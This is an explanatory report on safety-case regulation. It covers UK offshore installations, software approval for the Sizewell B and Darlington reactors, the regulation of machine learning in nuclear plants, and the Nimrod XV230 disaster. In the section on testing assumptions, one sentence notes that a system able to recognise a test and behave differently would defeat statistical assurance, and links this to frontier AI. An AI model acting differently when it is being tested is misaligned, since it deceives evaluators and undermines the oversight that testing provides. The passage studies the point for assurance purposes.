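| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | £200,000 | £60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | £2 million | £600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | £20 million | £6 million |

The two sets of values differ by a factor of just over three, while the range of probabilities changes the ceiling by a factor of a hundred. An operator that wanted to avoid building the £1.5 million wall would therefore do better to dispute the frequency of explosions than the value of a life. An assessor would find that argument harder to check, because explosions of this size are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency on platforms of the same design.

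In the bottom row, the risk to each worker matters as well as the cost. The offshore industry has typically treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, from all causes together, as the most any worker should face. Someone who spends half the year on board would face a 1 in 2,000 chance of death per year from this explosion alone. HSE expects a more rigorous demonstration as the risk approaches the limit, and above it cost may not matter at all.

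Because such calculations can mislead, HSE advises using cost-benefit analysis "cautiously", to support engineering arguments. It pays particular attention when an operator uses calculated risks to justify leaving out a safety measure. If good practice or engineering judgement favours the wall, the operator must explain in detail why the calculation should take precedence.

### What assessors lean on

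An assessor would normally start with relevant good practice, before any calculation of risk. If a recognised code specifies a blast wall between a compressor room and living quarters, the operator must build one or justify its alternative. Even an operator that argues from calculated risk can satisfy HSE by showing that the risk is no higher than it would be under good practice. So although the law does not prescribe a design, assessors and operators share a fairly detailed idea of what an adequate platform looks like.

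HSE had to help create that shared idea. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) reports that HSE and the industry agreed on a list of 61 "exemplars" for HSE to assess first, including at least one case from every North Sea operator. HSE's comments would help operators write and revise the rest. Today HSE asks each operator to fill in its initial review template and strongly encourages it to complete the specialists' templates as well. HSE finds that this speeds up assessment and improves the cases. The templates also show operators in advance what each specialist will look for, which makes a goal-setting regime somewhat more like a checklist.

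HSE's principles also refer operators to guidance from their own trade association on ALARP decisions and on uncertainty in risk analysis. This lets assessors draw on the industry's experience, but it gives the companies some influence over the standard by which HSE judges them. Woolfson's complaint about companies' influence over regulations could apply here too.

Assessors can also draw on data and physics. HSE's *Offshore statistics* lists records of hydrocarbon releases going back to 1992 and data on the equipment population from 1992 to 2016. An analyst can use the two together to estimate how often a given type of valve leaks in a year of service. Engineers can test how gas spreads through a room, or how long a steel beam keeps its strength in a fire, without waiting for an accident.

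With these resources, assessors can settle much of what they have to judge about a conventional platform. Hardly anyone disputes that leak records and detector tests are relevant evidence, but there is less agreement about methods. HSE's 1995 evaluation found that the adequacy of risk models and data was a recurring issue across cases, as was the lack of meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection. The blast wall example shows that the ALARP test leaves a wide range of possible answers about what risk is tolerable.

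The management system probably leaves the most to the assessor's discretion. HSE lists what it should include, such as permits to work, training and incident investigation. An assessor can check that the case describes a sensible permit system, but can only predict whether the night shift will follow it. Piper Alpha had a permit system that workers did not always follow.

Burness Paull's *New 2026 CCUS and hydrogen rules for offshore* reports that the same safety case duties now apply to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. Assessors will have less to rely on when judging these new uses of the sea.

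### Testing the case against the platform

HSE accepts a case without verifying it, so inspectors later visit installations to check whether a sample of the controls described in the case work in practice. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes HSE as saying that it inspects higher-hazard installations and poorer performers more often and in greater depth. Operators must run a verification scheme, in which independent, competent people examine the equipment on which safety depends. They also review the case every five years and send HSE a summary of each review. HSE can order an earlier review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation.

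Inspections have repeatedly found a gap between accepted safety cases and practice offshore. From 2004 to 2007, in its KP3 programme, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which legally needed an accepted safety case to operate, to see how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment. Performance varied widely, and inspectors found that senior managers were not making enough use of the maintenance data they had.

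Maintenance is still a problem. In 2024, HSE's inspectors rated 30 per cent of the topics they assessed as poor, very poor or unacceptable, according to a summary of HSE's report by Astutis, a training company. They recorded 616 instances of non-compliance and found the most problems in maintenance and the control of work. HSE concentrates on the worse performers, so the average installation is probably in better condition than these results imply. Still, control of work includes the permits and isolations that failed on Piper Alpha. In December 2025, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) identified failure to isolate equipment properly as one of the main causes of hydrocarbon releases, and warned that inspectors were still finding serious problems.

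A recent leak raises doubts about design as well as maintenance. In April 2025, 95.3 kilograms of gas escaped on Shell's Penguins production vessel, less than three months after the vessel started up. That is about three times the most likely figure for the first leak on Piper Alpha, although the gas did not ignite and the crew shut down production. HSE inspectors then identified "unsuitable plant design". Shell had been advised to change the design more than six years before the release, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026). Penguins could not lawfully have started production without an accepted safety case, so the assessors either did not see the flaw or did not think it serious enough to withhold acceptance.

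### Cases that are too long to use

A safety case is supposed to be a working document that the people who run the platform consult and keep up to date. Operators and inspectors told Burger that cases kept growing and were becoming less usable as a result. One operator described the safety case as a document "that few people read". In 1995 sceptics in the industry were already objecting to a "mountain of paperwork", and one company resented having to write separate cases for installations with identical designs.

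The assessment procedure is probably one reason safety cases grow longer. At the end, the operator has to revise the case to reflect every clarification and assessment issue, which usually means adding text, and no step requires anyone to remove any. The same document also has to serve both the assessor and the supervisor on the night shift, although the assessor needs much more detail.

Under HSE's principles, a safety case should present its main arguments "clearly and succinctly" and leave supporting studies in separate documents, but anything essential to the argument must stay in the case itself. Safety representatives are entitled to a summary of the case's main features. Workers in the 1995 study wanted more summaries, as well as information about their own worksites. Companies no longer have to resubmit their cases every three years, which removed some paperwork, but Burger's review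 found no further ways to reduce the burden on them.

### Whether the regime has made platforms safer

Few workers now die on British installations. HSE counted eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, according to the trade publication Oil & Gas Advancement, when about 332 installations were operating and the workforce was equivalent to 33,664 full-time workers. The total excludes helicopter crashes, including one in 2009 that killed 16 people. Nobody died in 2024, the latest year for which HSE has published a full annual report. These figures mostly reflect falls and other accidents that injure one or two people, so they are a poor measure of the risk of another Piper Alpha.

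Hydrocarbon releases are a better guide, because a fire or explosion like the one on Piper Alpha starts with a leak. OEUK's *Health & Safety* reports no major release for a fifth consecutive year. The trend in all reportable releases is less encouraging. The minutes of a meeting of regulators, companies and unions (Wilson, 2025, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)*) record HSE's view that performance had declined over the previous couple of years. Releases up to September 2025 were back to about the 2022 level, and equipment condition accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of them. According to HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025), the regulator had already warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating.

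In its 1995 evaluation, HSE tried to measure the effect of safety cases more directly. It compared the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements in thirteen safety cases that contained enough figures. Expected deaths on those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall, so the typical installation improved much less.

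These were also the operators' own calculations, and nobody could check them by counting deaths. The reduced figure was 1.19 expected deaths a year on thirteen installations, but the whole British sector later recorded only 0.8 deaths a year. The calculations may still have been right, because expected deaths include rare catastrophes that don't happen in most decades.

In Burger's review, 20 of 21 respondents to the companies' survey, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. The review concluded that the regime had achieved its objective of reducing the risk of major accidents, but the opinions of a few dozen people who work with safety cases can't establish that. Their answers are better evidence that the industry no longer wants to get rid of safety cases.

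Even 30 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that safety cases had worked. Suppose that, without safety cases, 300 installations each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year. Over 30 years, the expected number of disasters is 0.9, and the chance of having none is about 41 per cent. If safety cases halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 64 per cent.

There is also no group of similar British platforms without safety cases to compare. Operators fitted emergency shutdown valves and made other changes soon after Piper Alpha, some because another law required it and some because they expected the new regulations. Of the 21 companies in the 1995 survey, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence, but the regulations came out of that report, so the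 two effects are hard to separate.

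## Sizewell B: approving reactor software with no agreed measure of its reliability

An offshore assessor who doubts a claim about leaks can check release records going back to 1992. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of HSE, had no such records in the early 1990s when it had to judge the safety case for software at Sizewell B, a new nuclear power station in Suffolk. The software would shut down the reactor if a dangerous fault occurred. According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), no British reactor had previously had a computerised primary safety system.

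The inspectorate had numerical targets for risk and well-established principles of reactor design, but no agreed method for estimating how often software would fail, and experts disagreed about which evidence would count. A minister told Parliament that the operator, Nuclear Electric, could not load fuel until the inspectorate had approved its case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). The station began generating in February 1995. The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025), was recently reviewing the case for running it until 2035.

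### What the software had to do

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as coolant temperature and neutron flux, which tracks the reactor's power. When a measurement passes its limit, the system "trips" the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. It also starts the pumps and operates the valves needed for that fault. Sizewell B's primary protection system does this in four parallel channels and acts when two agree. Some of its limits depend on continuous calculation, which is one reason to use a computer. Robin Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists calculations of the power along each fuel rod and of how close the coolant is to the kind of boiling that would let the fuel overheat.

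In *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, David Welbourne explains how reliable a reactor protection system must be. He was an engineer at NNC, which helped to demonstrate the integrity of Sizewell B's system to the inspectorate. Many national regulators wanted releases of radioactivity less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. If the protection system fails on a fraction p of these occasions, 10 × p must be below one in a million, so p must be below one in 10 million.

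Welbourne thought nobody could justify claiming a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for a single system, however well made, because one human error can disable all of its channels. Sizewell B therefore has a second protection system, which uses hard-wired circuits and no software. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), by a study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, sets out the required limits of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the computer system and 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired system. If the two fail independently, both will fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million.

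### Why software defeats the usual estimates

Engineers can often estimate a safety system's reliability from how often its parts break. If each of four channels is out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four will be out of order together only one hundred-millionth of the time. Software instead fails because of design mistakes, many of which are present from the start. Sizewell B's four channels ran identical copies of the software, so a set of readings that made one copy fail could make them all fail.

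Engineers also can't give software a safety margin as they would a steel beam. A beam that holds twenty tonnes will normally hold nineteen, but a program can handle temperature readings of 300 and 302 degrees correctly and fail at 301. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress has become too great. Testing it under extreme conditions therefore gives little assurance that it will work under ordinary ones.

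A program that always does the same thing with the same inputs can still be given a probability of failure, because nobody knows exactly what readings the next emergency will produce, or which readings would expose a mistake the programmers have not found.

### How much testing can show

The most direct way to estimate this probability is to simulate emergencies and count the failures. Suppose the software fails on a fraction p of demands. It will pass one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the testers need a clean run so long that software with failure probability p would complete it with probability no more than 1 − C:

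(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality on dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, this is 4.605 divided by 0.0010005, or 4,603 tests. Each test on the Sizewell B equipment took about five minutes, so one rig working without a break would need the running times below.

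| Failure probability to be shown, at 99% confidence | Tests needed, with no failure | Time at five minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 46 million | 440 years |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The tests are a random sample of real demands.** The simulator has to produce each kind of emergency in proportion to how often the reactor will face it. If it leaves out a kind that makes up 1 in 500 real demands, and the software fails on all of those, the true failure probability is at least 1 in 500 however many tests it passes. A system that could recognise a test and behave differently would also break this assumption, which matters for frontier AI.
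- **The tests are independent.** The result of one must not affect the next, and the testers must choose each demand afresh. Ten thousand slight variations on the same pipe break would tell them much less than 10,000 separately drawn emergencies.
- **The software and its surroundings stay the same.** The European rocket Ariane 5 failed after its designers reused software from Ariane 4, because it met conditions during launch for which nobody had designed it. Repairs also change the software. If a test fails and the programmers correct the mistake, they may introduce another, so the count should start again.
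- **Somebody judges every result correctly.** If the checking method misses half of all failures, the testers need about twice as many clean results.

The 99 per cent figure means that software that fails as often as 1 time in 1,000 would pass the tests at most 1 time in 100. Software that has passed is not necessarily 99 per cent likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before testing.

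### The limits of other evidence

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, took up the question of prior belief. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some number of hours, t₀, without failing. On their way of modelling ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

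An observer with no strong prior belief about a system's reliability, who has seen it run for some time without failure, can give it only an even chance of running as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. To reach even odds on a million hours after such a short test, the observer must essentially have believed in that level of reliability beforehand. The argument was aimed mainly at civil aviation, where some equipment was required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning, an observer would need about 114,000 years of failure-free testing to give such equipment an even chance of running a billion hours without failure.

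They then asked what else could justify a strong prior belief. A developer's record helps only a little. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will succeed is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

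Removing faults brings diminishing returns, since testers tend to find the ones that cause frequent failures first. By the 40th failure of one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure the system had reached, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Using two programs written by different teams helps less than expected, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can rule out certain faults, but only in a formal description of the system, which may not match the real plant.

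Littlewood and Strigini thought combining all this evidence would support a somewhat stronger claim, but still one far weaker than the most demanding applications required. They thought a regulator could instead decide on other grounds, as aviation authorities did by relying on good development practice, or designers could arrange the plant so that the software did not need to be extremely reliable.

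Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. Doubts about the simulator and the method of checking results then mattered more. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Some practitioners they respected still rejected probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability.

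### What the inspectorate asked for

The inspectorate's assessors used its Safety Assessment Principles, which have no legal force, as their benchmark. The principles included a "special case procedure" for equipment whose technology rules out the traditional ways of showing that it is sound. Hunns and Wainwright (1992), who were both inspectors there, explain in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* that the inspectorate had developed a version of this procedure specifically for protection software.

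Under this procedure the operator had to offer several different lines of argument, which safety engineers call "legs". In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister summarised the demands as excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. These later became two legs.

The production leg concerned how the developers had worked. The inspectorate looked for a quality assurance programme and compliance with IEC 880, an international standard for reactor software. It wanted to trace each design feature to a stated requirement and to have people other than the designers check the work. The plan also had to cover commissioning tests and control of later changes.

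The other leg was a fresh examination of the finished product. Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into independent assessment as the developer had put into the system, whereas in defence an independent assessor might spend a few per cent of the development budget. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to examine the source code without running it, as Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. Such tools handle only some features of a programming language, so analysts may first have to translate the code, which is slow and can introduce errors. According to Welbourne, the inspectorate also required a demonstration that the installed code matched the source code. Without that check, a mistake by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could go undetected even if the analysis of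 the source code were perfect.

The procedure also required dynamic tests of the complete hardware and software, using changing signals chosen from the range expected in operation. The safety case assessors, including the inspectorate, considered the development process, the code analysis and these tests together. They agreed that the software met the 1 in 1,000 requirement.

Others thought that they should also have run statistical tests of the kind the formula describes, with simulated emergencies in realistic proportions. These tests would have given greater confidence in the same claim without supporting a more ambitious one. Littlewood, a leading advocate of statistical testing, chaired the Advisory Committee's study group. Hunns and Wainwright, two of the inspectors who had defended the special case procedure, attended as its observer and technical secretary, according to the membership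 list in the published edition of its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The group still found that there "seemed to be no objective basis" for settling whether the extra confidence was necessary.

Running 4,600 tests would have taken little more than two weeks, so time was probably not the main obstacle. Getting the simulator and the checking of results right would have been harder. Even so, the inspectorate accepted the claimed reliability without a direct measurement of it. The study group recommended that future cases for reactor protection include such a measurement.

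### Combining different kinds of evidence

The study group offered assessors a rough ranking of evidence. Other things being equal, it placed proof that a type of failure cannot happen above statistics showing that it is rare, numbers above general descriptions of quality, and direct evidence about the software's behaviour above evidence about its development. The ranking only gives an order, so an assessor still cannot tell how much code analysis, for example, would make up for 1,000 missing tests.

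Two legs are most useful when they would not both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the testing is misleading and a 5 per cent chance that the code analysis is. If these errors are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.25 per cent. But if the testers and the analysts worked from the same list of requirements, and that list omitted a dangerous fault, both legs will miss it. The chance that both are misleading could then be close to 5 per cent. The study group found the case for several legs intuitively appealing but "surprisingly difficult to put on a more formal footing".

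ALARP was similarly difficult to apply, because nobody could calculate how much a better programming method would reduce the chance of a failed trip. The inspectorate relied on accepted good practice and engineering judgement instead. The study group thought that ALARP, as people then understood it, did not cover the *amount of evidence*, and that the operator and regulator could negotiate this.

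### Limiting how much depended on the software

The inspectorate also limited the reliability an operator could claim. In 1991 it judged that software that fully met the special case procedure could support a claim of just under 1 failure in 10,000 demands. It did not think anyone could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques of the time. The Sizewell B case needed only 1 in 1,000, which left a margin for errors in the assessors' judgement.

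The hard-wired backup made this modest claim sufficient, though it did not cover everything. A minister explained in Hansard (1989) that the computer system would protect against all faults and the backup against the "less unlikely" ones. Some illustrative figures show why this could be acceptable:

| Fault | How often it happens | Protection | Unprotected faults per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Once a year | Software and backup | 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million |
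| Rare | Once in 10,000 years | Software only | 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million |
| Fairly frequent, missed by the backup | Once in 10 years | Software only | 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000 |

The rare fault happens so seldom that its risk is low even without a backup. The third row is the dangerous one, because the fault is fairly common and only the software, whose reliability is unproven, can prevent an accident. An assessor can also vary the software's assumed failure probability to see how much the plant's risk depends on it. If the software fails on 1 demand in 100, every result in the last column becomes ten times worse.

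Multiplying the two systems' figures assumes that they fail independently. The study group thought this unbelievable for two complex programs. As a rule of thumb, it suggested that a second, different program would improve reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Independence is easier to believe when one system is very simple and hard-wired, because engineers can examine it thoroughly enough to rule out some kinds of design mistake. Even then, an earthquake or a fire might disable both systems unless the designers have protected and separated them.

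Critics objected to the backup as well as the software. In June 1992 HSE's own nuclear advisory committee formally raised its members' concerns that the software was complex enough to hide design faults and that the backup did not cover every fault. The Independent reported that the inspectorate had itself asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the backup was inadequate.

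The British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter the following January. According to *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993), the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program 100,000 lines long. It found gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and suggested upgrading the backup. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager welcomed the suggestions but replied that the overall safety case did not depend on perfect software.

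He was right that the claim allowed for some failures. But the society questioned whether anyone could be confident of even a modest reliability figure for a program of that size, and there was no second system for the rarer faults. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate replied that it was already addressing every safety issue in the letter, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system. Hansard also records about 300 postcards from the public and an opposition MP's call for an independent investigation. A minister responded to the MP by pointing to the inspectorate's own assessment, which left the inspectorate to judge its critics' objections as well as make the decision.

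### Darlington and the cost of deciding late

The Canadian nuclear regulator had already faced this problem at Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In 1982 the operator, Ontario Hydro, decided with the regulator's agreement to run the decision-making logic of both systems on computers. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994) note that Canada had not done this before, so it was unclear what procedures to follow in developing and licensing the software.

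The two programs, one with 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other with 13,000 lines of Pascal, were small compared with Sizewell B's. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility, says that the regulator raised concerns in 1987. By then the work was well advanced. The regulator held up the licence and asked David Parnas, a computer scientist, what would be enough to show that the systems were safe.

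Parnas wanted a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, which reviewers could compare with a description of what the code actually did. *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, by Parnas, Asmis and Madey, sets out this approach. The descriptions were tables. A simplified entry might require a trip whenever the neutron flux exceeds its limit and specify what should happen if a sensor gives an impossible reading. Reviewers would check that the code gave the required result in each case. They would then be answering thousands of small questions, on which two competent people should agree, instead of one general question about whether the software was good.

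Ontario Hydro also ran the system against randomly generated emergencies and recorded about 10,000 successful trips. Welbourne understood that the claim for each shutdown system was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If all 10,000 tests met the assumptions above and none failed, they would give about 63 per cent confidence in that claim. They would give 99 per cent confidence only in a weaker claim of about 1 failure in 2,200 demands. The tests were useful, but the claim of 1 in 10,000 also needed support from the comparison of code with requirements.

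*Software certification experience in the Canadian nuclear industry* (2011) recounts that the regulator approved the first licence in 1990 and gave Ontario Hydro several years for further work. The late demands and the design were both expensive. After commissioning, the operator could not get approval to change the software because it was not feasible to show that the software would remain as reliable after a change. A safety case for software therefore has to allow for later changes, or the operator may be unable to fix a known shortcoming.

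British inspectors learned from Darlington. Hansard (1992) records that they had been meeting regulators from Canada, the United States and France for several years, and Welbourne links the comprehensive demands at Sizewell B to the Canadian experience. In Canada, the designer, the utility and the regulator later agreed on a closely defined set of standards, which they applied to a Canadian-designed reactor in Korea. Kurt Asmis, of the Canadian regulator, described an approval model for software that began with Darlington and developed over 15 years.

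The two regulators also differed over the backup. Darlington relied on two computerised systems, each with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If their failures were fully independent, the probability of both failing would be 1 in 100 million. Under the British study group's rule of thumb, two different programs might achieve only about 1 in 100,000. The two systems stopped the reactor in physically very different ways, but that would not help if both programs failed to detect the same emergency.

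### From a special case to written guidance

The inspectorate began writing down its approach while still assessing Sizewell B. Wainwright drafted a guide to protection software in 1991, and the 1992 edition of the Safety Assessment Principles listed what a software case should cover. The current principle, ESS.27, calls the two legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building measures". ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems*, now in its seventh issue, guides assessors in applying the principles. It tells them to treat chips configured with a hardware description language like software, so a designer cannot avoid scrutiny by moving the logic onto a chip.

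In an example framework from EDF Energy (2024), an operator applies the two legs to bought-in devices. For the first leg, it compares the manufacturer's development process with an international standard and fills any gaps with compensating work, such as tests of individual modules. For the second, it chooses from a list of independent checks that includes code analysis, black-box testing and records of earlier use. These requirements are much more predictable than the demands at Darlington, but someone must still decide whether the compensating work is adequate and how many checks are enough.

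The guidance also allows judgement about how developers work. At Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, the developer chose a tool called Funbase to help write the protection software. ONR (2022) agreed to the choice, then inspected the people, the process and the product to judge whether the tool would give "proportionate confidence" in the final design.

Statistical testing, which the assessors had not required at Sizewell B, gradually became part of British practice. EDF Energy (2012) included it in the safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, EDF has adopted methods developed at the university. Engineers at Dungeness B, an older station, ran 395 statistical tests on a data processing and control system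 without a failure and reported at least 98 per cent confidence that it met its safety claim. Passing 395 tests gives that level of confidence for a failure probability below 1 in 100, a far easier target than a main protection system has to meet.

Hinkley Point C will use MALPAS again. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes the work as the tool's biggest formal proof yet. None of these methods has ended the need for several legs of argument. Research for ONR concluded that no single method could accurately estimate software reliability.

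Pressure to claim higher reliability also returned. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system proposed for the UK EPR had to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. ONR required the companies behind the design to justify revised figures for its protection systems, separately and in combination.

Backups without software now count as relevant good practice. When ONR assessed Rolls-Royce's small reactor design, it welcomed a hard-wired protection system as a way to achieve independence from the main one. The designers gave the hard-wired system a higher safety class than the main system.

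### Machine learning in nuclear safety cases

The 1997 study group advised against using neural networks in systems that need high integrity, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and people can't readily validate their recommendations. ONR has since prepared to assess machine learning and has not adopted a general ban. It commissioned *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) to find out whether its existing approach would work. ONR reported that the research found the approach "fundamentally sound" but suggested improvements.

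An assessor can have a sound general approach and still not know what a good case looks like. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency tried out a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through possible uses of a technology before anyone deploys it widely. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes their conclusion that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI. ONR then ran a second project from September 2025 to March 2026, with £261,028 of government money, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*.

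In March 2026 the safety consultancy Adelard completed two research reports for ONR. Robin Bloomfield, one of its consultants, had been a member of the 1997 study group. ONR's route map (2026) suggests the core elements of a framework for assessing systems that use machine learning, and the research needed to regulate them. It compares the risk of deployment with how autonomously a system acts and with the consequences if it fails. This follows the reasoning used at Sizewell B, where the evidence required for the software depended on what other protections could stop a fault from causing an accident.

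The two legs are harder to apply to neural networks. At Sizewell B and Darlington, reviewers could compare code with a statement of what it should do. The code that runs a neural network may be short and correct, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody has written down what each should be. Assessors would therefore have to rely more on testing, despite its assumptions, or claim less reliability for the network and rely more on a backup.

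ONR has begun with relatively contained uses of AI. The second sandbox examined two applications in which a model learns from labelled examples to identify, categorise or flag things in images or video (ONR, May 2026).

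## Nimrod XV230: an approved safety case that was wrong

The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, did not resolve the most serious hazard, that leaking fuel could touch a very hot pipe. The assessors at Sizewell B had to judge evidence on which experts disagreed, but nobody disputes that fuel must not touch such a pipe. The people responsible for checking the Nimrod case approved it anyway. On 2 September 2006, the year after they finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

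The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), devotes several chapters to the safety case.

### The fire

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the offshore industry, recounts the aircraft's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in flight, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist in another bay. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew had no chance of putting out the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

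The heat came from a duct that carried air at about 400°C through a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. SPE describes the bay as a "spaghetti junction" of fuel pipes, with nine of the aircraft's more than 400 fuel couplings. Refuelling in flight pumped fuel in faster and at higher pressure, which made overflows and leaks more likely. Fuel probably overflowed from a tank, ran back along the fuselage and reached the duct through a gap in its insulation, where it became hot enough to ignite. A leaking coupling is the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, so nobody can be certain where the fuel came from, but the Review had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

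The danger had built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack, with more hot ducting, in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The RAF tolerated many fuel leaks because the prevailing belief was that safety depended on removing ignition sources, and nobody analysed the maintenance records for trends. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which the Review thought should have been a "wake up call".

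### A safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards open

Military regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for aircraft, including those already in service. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturers, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

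BAE Systems had to identify the aircraft's hazards and assess how well the existing design and procedures controlled them. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with no rating of the risk. For many of these, it made only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

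BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that it was complete. The project team and QinetiQ signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). QinetiQ had not read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and called H73 "Tolerable", and the fleet kept flying.

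Nobody from RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped to write the safety case. Very few people there knew it existed, although the base's engineers dealt with the fuel leaks and could have told BAE Systems about them.

### Why each party accepted it

Each organisation assumed that another had done the careful work. BAE Systems planned its phases poorly and rushed them, and the Review found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person with little supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ never settled its own role and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The second and third approvals therefore provided almost no evidence about the aircraft.

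The ministry was also approving a document it had commissioned, on the advice of a company it was paying. It had no outside regulator comparable to HSE that could send the case back. Its logistics organisation was under orders to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that anyone who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to be on top of the budget.

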